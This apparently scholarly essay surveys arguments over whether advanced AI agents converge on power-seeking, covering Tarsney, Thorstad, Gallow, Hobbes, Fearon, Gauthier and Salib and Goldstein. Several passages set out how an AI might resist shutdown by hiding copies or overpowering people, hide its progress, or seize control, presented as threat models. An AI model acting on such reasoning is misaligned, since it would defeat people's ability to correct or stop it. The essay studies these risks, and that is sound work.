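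A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice point. Following it gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this assignment of probabilities a lottery. A position in the tree comes with a set of lotteries, one for each strategy the agent could follow from there. The agent maximizes expected utility, so it moves to the position whose set contains the best lottery by its own utility function. Tarsney doubts the arguments that every capable agent must behave this way, but adopts the assumption because it is standard in the field.

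He represents ignorance about the agent's final goals by drawing its utility function at random, under three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely a utility function is. The distribution must not rule out any region of possible utility functions. The probability that the agent values every outcome equally must be zero, because such an agent would have no goals. He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or evenly spread.

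Suppose a ranking puts one position above another, and a random agent has to choose between the two. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

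Tarsney then defines four ways in which one position can give an agent more power than another:

| Relation | What the stronger position offers | Strongest form of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | strict |
| Interiority | a set of lotteries that extends beyond the weaker one's in every direction | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | as for inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | weak |
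| Permuted interiority | as for interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | strict |

Strict convergence follows when one set of options includes another, because extra options can't lower the best expected utility and some utility functions will favour one of the extras. Survival nearly fits this condition. A destroyed agent has a single lottery left, and if it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival only adds to its options. Free information also fits, since an agent can always act as though it had never received it.

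### Resources and interiority

If all-purpose resources really helped with everything, they would satisfy a relation called interiority. Suppose exactly one of three projects will succeed: Ruth's organ, Tomasz's beetle or Ines's recordings. An agent without money can raise any one project's chance of success to 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. With money, it can raise that chance to 80%, leaving the others 10% each. An agent that cares only about the organ gets an expected utility of 0.8 with money and 0.5 without.

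The same goes for any other utility function in this case. Moving from poor to rich adds 0.15 × (3 × the best utility − the sum of all three) to expected utility, which is positive unless the agent values the three outcomes equally. A randomly drawn agent will therefore choose the money with probability 1, and will accept some risk to get it. If trying for the money had a probability *p* of ending with the beetle instead, the agent that cares only about the organ would still try as long as (1 − *p*) × 0.8 is greater than 0.5, so it would accept any risk below 37.5%.

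But suppose the last speakers of the dialect distrust people with money, so that a rich agent can raise Ines's project only to 45%. An agent that cares only about the recordings would then prefer to stay poor. Interiority fails in this case, as it does whenever wealth makes even one outcome harder to achieve. It also fails whenever the poorer agent could already rule out one of the outcomes, because no larger set can then surround its options on every side. Tarsney accepts that fitting resources to this relation takes quite a lot of idealization, and he thinks real options will rarely if ever satisfy inclusion or interiority, since most choices rule out some options.

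The philosopher J. D. Gallow complains that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. Tarsney grants that his first two proofs are elementary, but replies that the results also show when an agent will give something up or take risks for a stronger position. He compares them to theorems about free information, which are informative even though information is almost never free.

### Comparing different kinds of power

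Under the two permuted relations, an agent can count as more powerful without keeping all its old options. The money that the dialect speakers distrust is an example. The alternative is joining their local society, which fixes the chances at 20% for the organ, 25% for the beetle and 55% for the recordings. Swapping the chances of the organ and the recordings puts this lottery strictly inside the set that the money offers. By Tarsney's result on permuted interiority, a random agent is therefore more likely to take the money. The convergence is strict but not absolute, because an agent that cares only about the recordings will join the society.

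Even strict convergence can fail if one option's relabelled set of lotteries is merely included in the other's. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the "up" lottery into one of the two "down" lotteries, so going down offers more power in the permuted sense. But an agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it prefers the second to the first. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it is equally likely to go up or down, and the extra lottery never changes which it does.

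An agent might also care about its own acts and dislike seeking power. Tarsney thinks such an aversion would rule out absolute convergence. It may not rule out the weaker forms, because someone who knew nothing about the agent would have as much reason to expect an attraction to power as an aversion to it. This reasoning assumes complete ignorance, so it has little bearing on an agent whose designers have trained it to avoid seeking power.

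### A choice that no ranking can predict

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking, such as a score for each position, can predict what a random agent would choose, and three outcomes are enough to show why.

In one position, the agent can remove any one of three outcomes, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An easily pleased agent finds two outcomes perfect and one terrible, so its utilities are 1, 1 and 0. Removing the terrible outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, whereas raising the probability of a good one gives 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. A hard-to-please agent has utilities of 1, 0 and 0. It gets 1/2 by removing a bad outcome and 3/5 by raising the probability of the good one.

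| Utilities | Remove one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 (easily pleased) | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

A random agent will almost certainly choose the position with removal if nearly all agents are easily pleased, and the other position if nearly all are hard to please. Both distributions of agents meet Tarsney's three conditions, as long as they leave some small probability for every other kind of utility function. So whichever position a complete ranking puts first, some permitted distribution makes agents likely to choose the other, and ranking the two equal doesn't avoid this problem.

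One natural score averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give that set. By that score, removal has more power (0.6875 against 0.65), yet the hard-to-please agent chooses to raise an outcome. Turner and colleagues' POWER avoids this problem only because it is always relative to a particular distribution of goals.

A prediction becomes possible with more information about the agent's goals. Suppose the best outcome has utility 1, the worst 0 and the middle one *m*. Removing the worst outcome gives an expected utility of (1 + m)/2 and raising the chance of the best gives (3 + m)/5, so the agent prefers removal when *m* is above 1/3. If the utilities are independent and evenly spread, *m* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and two-thirds of agents choose removal. The two-thirds figure depends on the assumption about how utilities are spread,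 and someone ignorant of the agent's goals doesn't have that information.

### Near-absolute power

The problem largely disappears when one option offers nearly absolute power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for an agent that maximizes expected utility, because the agent can choose its favourite outcome. Tarsney thinks real agents are very unlikely to have such power, but expected utility changes smoothly with the available probabilities, so coming close is almost as good.

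Suppose a third position lets the agent give any outcome a 98% chance, leaving 1% for each of the others. The hard-to-please agent then gets an expected utility of 0.98, far more than the 0.6 it could get by raising an outcome's chance in the ordinary way. The easily pleased agent gets 0.99, slightly less than the 1 it gets from removal. No agent with utilities between 0 and 1 can lose more than 0.02 by choosing the third position over any other, and some gain a great deal. Even a small penalty for choosing it would therefore deter the easily pleased agent but not the hard-to-please one.

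That is why Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, unless seeking it would require great sacrifices or they can already expect to do very well without it. He expects convergence to predict relatively little if future AI systems live in a world like the present human one, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power, and pursuing power is usually risky and rules out other things people might want, such as a quiet private life.

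## Why do some philosophers doubt the prediction?

Even a proof that power helps with almost every goal would not tell us how much power agents will try to get, or what they will do to get it. The philosopher David Thorstad presses this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations.
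- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and disastrously lose its power.

Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he might compromise these values now and then, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large sum. Anyone who predicts that AI systems will disempower humanity therefore has to show that the systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept them to gain power.

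A defender of the prediction can accept all this. If Thorstad's utility function includes his scruples, robbing the bank doesn't serve his goals as a whole, and decision theory predicts that he won't do it. The example is convincing because we know roughly what people like Thorstad care about, but we know much less about what a system more capable than any human would care about besides its main task.

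Proponents usually fill this gap by arguing that engineers will fail to give AI systems the goals they intended. Thorstad replies that some failure of this kind would be unsurprising and need not matter much. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would have a flawed goal, but it would threaten humanity only if it cared far too little about people losing control, or cared about something else enough to outweigh that loss.

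In one of the more striking known failures, an agent rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a machine to cure cancer as fast as possible and finding that it has given everyone alive tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad put a version of Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. It refused, on the grounds that the aim was to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

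An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do if it could act. But it counts against the idea of a machine that gives everyone cancer because nobody told it not to. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad called this the wise fool problem, in which writers imagine an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand the reasons against doing so. One reply, based on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that an agent could understand those reasons and not be moved by them. Thorstad accepts this possibility but wants an argument that it will happen.

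### Avoiding shutdown and seizing control

Thorstad thinks theorists turned to mathematics partly because such informal arguments had failed to persuade people. He concentrates on the theorem by Turner and colleagues about keeping options open, since most later results build on it. He first objects that the theorem supports the wrong claim. It concerns whether agents will avoid shutdown, which he thinks matters mainly at a late stage of the argument. If an AI system were already trying to take control of humanity, the theorem would help explain why an attempt to switch it off might fail, but not why the system was trying to take control in the first place.

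Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad considers two arguments from the theorem to this conjecture. The first is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and needs to stop people from closing them. But getting rid of people might also close options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with, and an agent can value its options without causing a catastrophe to keep them. The second is that the theorem is already about power. But in the theorem's sense, an agent gains power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales.

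The best reply is that the theorem also applies to agents that don't already want control. The patient robot in the corridor avoids the switched-off room under three-quarters of reward functions, and most of those have nothing to do with people. If a robot with a harmless goal has a motive to stay on, it also has a motive to stop whoever holds the switch from turning it off.

A robot could try to avoid shutdown in several ways, however. It might hide a copy of itself, or make itself so useful that nobody wants to turn it off. Suppose that being useful leaves a 2% risk of shutdown, while trying to overpower everyone has a 10% chance of failing and ending in shutdown. Then even a robot that cared only about staying on should make itself useful. The theorem doesn't supply these percentages, and they would be different for a system that could hardly fail. Thorstad therefore seems right that the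 theorem doesn't go as far as predicting that a robot would try to take control. Resistance to shutdown would still be a serious problem, because it would take away people's simplest way of correcting a mistake.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the switched-off state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other but can never leave, and it only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep.

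In the robot's corridor, this amounts to replacing the switched-off room with a locked dormitory of, say, 30 beds. If each bed and each of the three rooms on the right gets its own independent reward, the place with the highest reward is in the dormitory 30 times in 33. A patient robot therefore turns left under about 91% of reward functions, up from 25% with the switched-off room.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad options. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case engineers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the beds are all much the same and value them about equally. But if the number of beds doesn't matter, it's hard to see why it should matter that shutdown is only one state.

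Building a Dreamland wouldn't solve much, because a robot that heads for the dormitory under 91% of reward functions won't do much work, and nobody would want one. Engineers could keep the dormitory locked until they wanted the robot to stop, but a robot that preferred the dormitory would then have a motive to get the door open.

The other option is more promising, though it changes the argument. If all 30 beds have the same reward, the robot goes back to turning left a quarter of the time. If it is also indifferent between the kitchen, the library and the greenhouse, it turns left half the time. The result therefore depends on how many outcomes differ in ways that the agent cares about. A defender can say that the world outside contains far more such differences than a dormitory or a dead machine. That is plausible for most goals that anyone would give a machine, but it relies on a claim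 about which goals are likely, and counting shuffled goals was meant to avoid relying on such a claim.

### Shuffled values and actual agents

Thorstad's last objection to the theorem is that agents act on the values they have, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, so it will shut itself down. If we swap the 3 with the value of some room, we describe a different agent, which won't shut itself down. To learn anything about real systems from this swap, we have to assume that the first agent could easily have turned out like the second.

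Thorstad doubts that such an assumption holds for agents that can learn values. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four acts, and in 18 of them he values a crime most. This does not show that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, or that thinking of more crimes would make him more dangerous. He expects something similar of a superintelligent system with imperfect moral learning and training data.

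This is a good objection to treating the proportion of shuffles as a probability, but it is weaker where an agent's history has left its values unsettled. Krakovna and Kramar shuffle only the rewards of states that training did not constrain, and Thorstad's upbringing presumably did constrain his attitude to old ladies. People also tend to extend their values to new situations in ways that other people recognise. Whether trained systems do so as reliably depends on how AI training works, which we can't learn from an analogy with one person's upbringing.

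Tarsney gives a reason to care about default tendencies even if training can remove them. If agents with most possible goals would seek power, the builders of a new agent can't easily be very confident before releasing it that theirs is an exception. Its intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goal, and they haven't yet seen what it does with a real opportunity to seek power. He adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. If half of all new agents would seek power by default, and training removed that tendency in 19 out of 20 of them, one new agent in 40 would still seek power.

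Thorstad can fairly ask where the "half" comes from, since nobody picks an AI system's goals at random. Tarsney doesn't claim that anybody does. He also says it is unclear whether removing bad tendencies will be difficult, and he is unsure how much weight to give the overall argument for catastrophe. His point about defaults weakens as the builders learn more about what their training has produced.

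### An agent called Sia

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants what Thorstad disputes. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He argues that even then, we can't predict most of what Bostrom predicts.

Gallow accepts that resources would plausibly be useful to Sia, but says she may not think them worth the trouble, just as he wouldn't spend the time it would take to try to make a billion dollars. Some people reply that getting resources would be little trouble for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that trouble is just something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about Sia's desires. His answer seems hasty, because if Sia could make the money in an afternoon instead of 30 years, she would have more time left for nearly anything else she wanted.

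Gallow sets a low bar for a convergent means. If Sia has *n* options, an option qualifies if the probability that she chooses it is above 1/*n*. With four options, a probability of 26% is enough.

He calls each complete way things could go a "world", and makes three assumptions about how much Sia likes each one. First, we expect her to like every world equally. Second, she is just as likely to like a world more than we expect as she is to like it less by the same amount. Third, knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes another.

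The worlds also include what Sia does, so getting rich and then calculating digits of π is a different world from calculating the same digits without getting rich. Gallow defends this by pointing out that a Sia who loves calculating π might not want to interrupt her calculations to dismantle humanity, even if she could calculate faster afterwards.

Gallow begins with decisions that Sia makes once. He proves that, for any two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. With three or more acts, though, some may be more likely than others to be the best.

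The reason is that some acts leave more to chance than others. If an act is certain to lead to one world, its expected utility is how much Sia likes that world, which may be very high or very low. If it might lead to any of four worlds, its expected utility is an average of how much she likes each one. Those four likings are unrelated, so the average will usually be middling. When each liking follows the same bell curve, the spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to √(Σ P_A(W)²), where P_A(W) is the probability of world *W* if Sia does act *A*, and the sum is over all worlds. The square root is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for two equally likely results and 0.5 for four. If Sia has one act of each of these three kinds, she chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

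So Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, but the bias is modest. Gallow also proves that when she has n acts to choose from, she chooses any given one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 25% when there are three. He sees no reason to think that getting resources generally leaves less to chance. Improving her own mind might well leave more to chance, because she can't be sure what she will choose afterwards.

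### Decisions with several stages

Resources are supposed to help later, so decisions with several stages matter more. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make them. A resolute agent picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, even if abandoning it later would be better by her own standards. A sophisticated agent works out what she will choose at each later stage and takes that into account now.

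Suppose someone offers Sia ten prizes, one a day, until she takes one. She must take the last prize if she refuses the other nine. Nine of her ten possible plans begin with waiting, so if each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, a resolute Sia has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day. A sophisticated Sia has the same chance of waiting, because she takes the first prize only if she likes it more than all nine others. In both cases, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later.

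The third bias is towards Sia keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between tea and coffee, or first acquire new desires that will make her choose tea. Keeping them lets her pick the better of two worlds, while changing them leads to only one. If nothing else about the three worlds affects the odds, there is a two-in-three chance that the one she likes best is one where she keeps her desires.

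None of this shows that Sia will try to stay alive. Gallow imagines offering her a choice between certain safety, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With a limit of three rounds, she has four possible plans, and three of them begin with a round of roulette. If all four are equally likely to be her favourite, she plays the first round with a probability of 75%.

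If that seems absurd, it is probably because the example treats being safe after no rounds, one round or two rounds as three unrelated worlds, although most agents would see little difference between them. Dreamland works in the same way, by giving each bed its own reward. Gallow's example shows that a preference for more choices isn't the same as a preference for survival, but it is much weaker evidence of how a likely agent would treat a revolver.

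Gallow concludes that we shouldn't think Sia is more likely than not to make choices that promote her survival, her intelligence, new technology or her stock of resources. Having more of these things doesn't reliably go with more certainty or more future choices. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If you ask him for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't say either.

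Gallow concludes that, for most items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which a random Sia is no more likely than not to pursue the item. But Bostrom claimed only that these items help in a wide range of situations, which leaves room for many exceptions. To refute that claim, Gallow would need to know which decisions are common, and he says he has no natural way to assign probabilities to decisions. As Tarsney says, Gallow and Thorstad mainly argue that the prediction lacks support.

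### A motor for the barge

An obvious reply to Gallow is that his models contain no act of building up means for later use. Sia can wait for a better prize, but she can't buy a tool. Relying on his proof about pairs of acts is also misleading when each "act" is a whole plan, because the claim about resources is that the best plan will usually begin by getting some. That can be true even if each plan in any pair is equally likely to be the better one.

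Suppose Sia has a barge on a long canal and three days to move it. She wants to get it as far east or as far west as possible, and we have no idea which. She can pole it 1 km a day in either direction, or spend the first day fitting a motor and then move it 10 km a day.

| Plan | Value if she wants it east | Value if she wants it west |
|---|---|---|
| Pole east for three days | 3 | −3 |
| Pole west for three days | −3 | 3 |
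| Fit the motor, then go east for two days | 20 | −20 |
| Fit the motor, then go west for two days | −20 | 20 |

For any two rows, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, as Gallow's proof requires. Yet her best plan always begins with the motor. Extra choices don't explain this, since she chooses between east and west on each of the last two days with or without a motor.

Gallow's way of sampling desires gives a very different answer. Sia has three possible first moves (east, west or motor) and two on each of the other days, which makes 12 plans, four of which begin with the motor. If the strengths of her desires for the 12 resulting worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, the probability that she fits the motor is exactly one in three, so by his standard the motor isn't a convergent means.

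The two calculations rest on different assumptions about Sia's desires. In the table, she cares only about where the barge ends up, and going further in the right direction is always better. Gallow allows her to care just as much about how it gets there. A Sia who wanted a quiet journey would use the pole. This difference also explains much of his disagreement with Tarsney, whose relations of inclusion and interiority require that a powerful agent and a weak one be able to reach the same outcomes. If having power is itself part of the outcome, neither relation can hold.

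The reply therefore defeats any suggestion that Gallow has shown resource-seeking to be unlikely. It doesn't show that resource-seeking follows from rationality alone, because it adds an assumption about what agents want. That assumption is fairly weak, since it leaves open which direction Sia prefers, and most people who ask a machine for something care much more about the result than about the exact sequence of steps. The motor also has to gain Sia more than she loses by stopping to fit it, as with the sand counter's solar panels.

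### Plans that survive surprises

Gallow and his critics both ask whether agents will converge on particular things. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, suggest that capable agents with distant goals converge on a type of plan, a robust one that still works when something goes wrong. For example, two travellers take a bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, only she can change her plan. Her money gives her power because it lets her adapt. What makes a plan robust depends on the agent's abilities as well as its goal, so a car does little to make a commuter's plan robust if the commuter can't drive.

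They call this goal robust power and distinguish it from what people mostly fear, which is control over the resources that people depend on. An AI with the goal of calculating π might spread hardy microbes through the galaxy to do the calculation. Or it might try to keep the economy healthy, so that somebody would always be making and improving chips, without seizing any factories. Resources may also not be worth what an agent must give up to get them. A mathematician would cross the street for $10 million, for example, but she might not give up years of mathematics for it.

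Levinstein and Rushing conclude that we should be agnostic about whether an advanced AI would seek dangerous control until we know its goal and how it could pursue that goal robustly. They personally estimate a 25% chance that it would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

Their distinction is useful, but it may separate robust plans from resources too sharply. The traveller who carries cash has the better plan, because the less an agent can foresee, the more it needs things it can use in many ways, and these are resources in the ordinary sense. An agent must also allow for people interfering. Levinstein and Rushing accept that an AI might turn aggressive if it saw people, or another AI that people might build, as a threat to its survival. But they also point out that an AI without a body might want people around to trade with, since it would need someone to do its physical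 work.

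## When does wanting resources mean taking them from others?

Ruth wants an organ to play, Tomasz wants a beetle to survive in the hills, and Ines wants a dialect preserved in an archive. These goals don't conflict, but all three people have applied for the same £10,000, and if Ruth gets it, the other two don't. Agents with unrelated final goals can become rivals because they want the same means. This depends on the means, since Ruth can learn to mend bellows without taking anything from Tomasz.

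In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people would fight over resources even if most of them wanted fairly little. In the chapter *Of the Difference of Manners*, he says that everyone has a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which lasts until they die. He explains that even someone content with moderate power may seek more, because she can't otherwise be sure of keeping what she has. Kings have the most power, and they work to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad. Hobbes's king wants more territory to hold on to what he already rules, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which wants more hardware to win more games. Hobbes's reason therefore applies even to an agent with an easily satisfied goal, as long as somebody could take away what it has.

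A later chapter, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, explains how this leads to conflict where no government can keep everyone in check. Hobbes thinks people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. They therefore have similar hopes of success, and when two people want something they can't both have, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field must expect others to take it. Hobbes thinks the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", or overpowering as many people as possible until nobody left is strong enough to be a danger. Because a few people enjoy conquest, even those who would gladly live within modest bounds couldn't survive for long by defence alone. Besides gain and safety, people also fight for reputation, over "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

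Hobbes uses "war" to mean a known readiness to fight, which can last for years without a battle. During such a time nobody farms, builds or ships goods, because nobody can count on keeping the results. People seeking security therefore destroy much of what they wanted to secure. Hobbes asks readers who doubt his view of human nature why they lock their chests at home, even though laws and armed officers protect them. But he also thinks fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life incline people towards peace, so the motives that start the war can also lead people to end it by accepting a common authority.

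### Power that costs nobody anything

Tarsney describes a case in which power causes no rivalry. Some friends ordering a pizza all like mushrooms and green peppers, and they are all so meek that if one asked for different toppings, the others would go along. Each has absolute power over the pizza, since each could get any toppings with certainty.

If two of the friends want different toppings and neither will defer, they can't both have the power to get their way. Tarsney thinks power is at least partly rivalrous in such cases, because one person can get their way only if the other can't stop them. He leaves open exactly when disempowering others is a convergent instrumental goal.

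The friends' power also lasts only as long as everyone else stays meek. Someone who wanted to be sure of getting her toppings every Friday for the next 30 years would have Hobbes's reason to make sure nobody could object.

### Why not settle?

Two sides claim a stock of 100 units, and fighting over it would destroy 20. If the odds are even, each side expects 0.5 × 80 = 40 units from a fight. Both would do better by agreeing to any split between 40–60 and 60–40.

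If one side has a 95% chance of winning, it expects 76 from fighting and the other side expects 4. A deal could still leave both sides better off than fighting, but the weaker side may get very little.

| First side's chance of winning | Destroyed by fighting | First side expects | Second side expects | Second side's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 95% | 20 | 76 | 4 | 4 to 24 |
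| 95% | 2 | 93.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 to 6.9 |

The range of possible deals is exactly as wide as the amount that fighting would destroy. An agent so powerful that it would almost certainly win, and destroy almost nothing in the process, would therefore gain almost nothing by settling.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to a war. He therefore finds many standard explanations of war incomplete, such as that no world government stops states from fighting, or that one state's defences frighten its neighbours. A good explanation must also show why the two sides didn't settle and avoid the losses of war. One can likewise ask Hobbes why two frightened farmers would fight when they could divide the land.

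One answer is that neither side knows how strong the other is. If each believes it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects 60 from fighting, and no split of 100 can give them both that much. They could compare evidence, but each would get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither can trust the other's claims. Hobbes's farmers have a related problem, since a peaceful man can't easily prove that he isn't one of the few who enjoy conquest.

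Another possible answer is that some things, such as a throne, can't be divided. Fearon finds this less convincing, because rivals can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. With a prize worth 100, a coin toss gives each side an expected 50, compared with 40 from fighting. But the loser of the toss gets nothing and could still expect 40 from fighting, so drawing lots works only if something makes the loser accept the result.

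### When the odds are about to change

Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some deal to fighting, but they can't reach it because at least one of them would have an incentive to break it.

The problem gets worse when one side is growing stronger. Say the stock yields 100 units a year for ten years, and a war would permanently settle who owns it but destroy 20 units of each year's yield. Each side has an even chance of winning this year, but from next year the rising side will have a 95% chance. If they fight now, each side expects 40 units a year, or 400 in total. If they share equally for ten years, each gets 500.

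Both sides would prefer to share, but the rising side won't keep a promise to do so. From next year it can expect 76 a year from fighting, so it will no longer settle for 50, and the declining side can't hope for more than 24. Even if the rising side hands over the whole 100 this year, the declining side will get at most 100 + 9 × 24 = 316 over the ten years, which is less than it can expect from attacking now.

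If only four years remain, a large payment in the first year could prevent the war, since 100 + 3 × 24 = 172 is more than the 160 that the declining side expects from fighting. If ten years remain, the rising side cannot pay enough in the first year to prevent it. War leaves the rising side worse off too, and it would commit to equal shares if it could. Fearon therefore blames preventive war on the inability to make binding promises rather than on the growth in power itself. A common authority of the kind Hobbes wanted could solve the problem by enforcing the deal.

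In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies this kind of bargaining model to people and artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human capabilities). He thinks both kinds of failure are especially likely between them. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to interpret how they work, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. Shifts in power could also make each side's promises hard to believe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes a similar argument about states, warning of a pre-emptive war when one state is close to building superintelligent AI.

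An AI that improves quickly is in the position of a rising power. People who expect to be much weaker than it next year have a reason to shut it down now, and if it can foresee this, it has a reason to hide its progress or act first. Both sides can have these reasons even if neither wants anything from the other except safety.

### Being the sort of agent that keeps agreements

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), asked whether rational agents could keep their promises without anyone to enforce them. He contrasted two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer does whatever best serves its interests at the time, so it breaks an agreement whenever it would gain by doing so. A constrained maximizer keeps a reasonably fair agreement even when it would gain more by breaking it, provided that it expects the others to comply too, and that it does at least as well when everyone complies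 as when nobody does. Gauthier argued that it is rational to be a constrained maximizer, because others will make agreements with such an agent that they would refuse to make with a less reliable one.

For this to work, others must be able to tell which kind of agent you are. In the earlier example, suppose two agents with even odds in a fight agree to share the stock of 100 equally. Keeping the agreement means disarming, so an agent that breaks it by surprise has a 90% chance of winning. If both keep it, each gets 50. If one breaks it, it expects 72 and the other expects 8. If they don't trust each other and fight openly, each expects 40.

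If everyone could read everyone else perfectly, constrained maximizers would get 50 from one another and straightforward maximizers would never get more than 40. If nobody could read anyone else, a straightforward maximizer would get 72 from anyone who trusted it. Gauthier thought people were somewhere in between, which he called "translucent".

Suppose 80% of agents are constrained maximizers. Two of them recognise each other 90% of the time, and a straightforward maximizer fools one of them 10% of the time. In every other meeting, the two agents fight openly. The average results are:

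- Constrained: 40 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 32 = 46.56
- Straightforward: 40 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 32 = 42.56

If the two rates are 70% and 30% instead, the averages are 43.68 for constrained maximizers and 47.68 for straightforward ones, so reliable agents no longer do better. An agent that only looks reliable does best, which gives everyone a motive to fake reliability.

It's unclear whether AI systems would be easier or harder to read than people. Goldstein's worry about uninterpretable systems suggests they would be harder. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions tools that AIs might develop to make systems easier to read, including ways of inspecting a system's internal workings to verify its commitments. Such a check would have to keep working after the agreement, since someone could retrain the system, or it might retrain itself.

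Critics of Gauthier, including Derek Parfit, have pointed out that a disposition can be worth having even though the acts it leads to are irrational. Being disposed to carry out terrible threats might benefit you, because nobody would then provoke you, but that hardly makes it rational to carry out a threat that has failed to deter someone. This is a serious objection if the question is whether an agent has a reason to keep its word. It matters less for predicting behaviour, because an agent that really has the disposition will keep its word whether or not doing so is rational.

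Inequality is a bigger problem for the prediction. When each side is equally likely to win a fight, each expects 40 from fighting and gets 50 from an equal split, so a constrained maximizer will keep to the split. At odds of 95 to 5, the stronger side expects 76 from fighting, and the equal split no longer meets Gauthier's condition. Gauthier did try to limit how much the stronger side could gain from its strength, arguing that bargaining should start from a position in which nobody has gained by making others worse off. But he accepted that when two parties are very unequal, the stronger may do best by coercing the weaker, and that his theory then gives it no reason to hold back, so any such reason would have to be something other than advantage.

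### Would a stronger AI still need people?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for a way to give people and AI systems more to lose from conflict. At present, an AI system is its company's property. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals would do better with a replacement that shares 80%, so it has a strong incentive to switch off or reprogram the first one. A system with long-term goals of its own would then have a motive to resist, and its resistance would give people even more reason to shut it down.

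Salib and Goldstein model conflict between people and an AI system as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Threatening the system with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects people to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off doesn't solve the problem either, because people can't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI systems become more capable.

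"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, as corporations can. A contract not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because nobody would be left to sue over a breach. But humans and AI systems could make billions of small deals, such as trading computing power for a cancer cure, and a war would end that trade.

Trade favors peace only if it is valuable and lasts long enough. Suppose a powerful AI expects a payoff of 76 from fighting, while peace gives it 60 now and 2 more from trade each year. The AI does better to keep the peace if trade will continue for more than eight years. But if it expects to stop needing people after three years, peace is worth only 66, and it does better to fight. People who foresaw that date would have the same reason to attack first as the declining side.

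Salib and Goldstein think people may have something to sell for much longer than many expect, even if AI becomes better at every job. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone less able than you if it frees your time for more valuable work. For example, an AI might produce 100 designs or 10 inspections in an hour, while a person produces 2 designs or 1 inspection. In the time the AI takes to do one inspection, it could make 10 designs. If it gives the person 6 designs to do the inspection instead, it comes out 4 designs ahead, and she gets 6 instead of the 2 she could have made herself.

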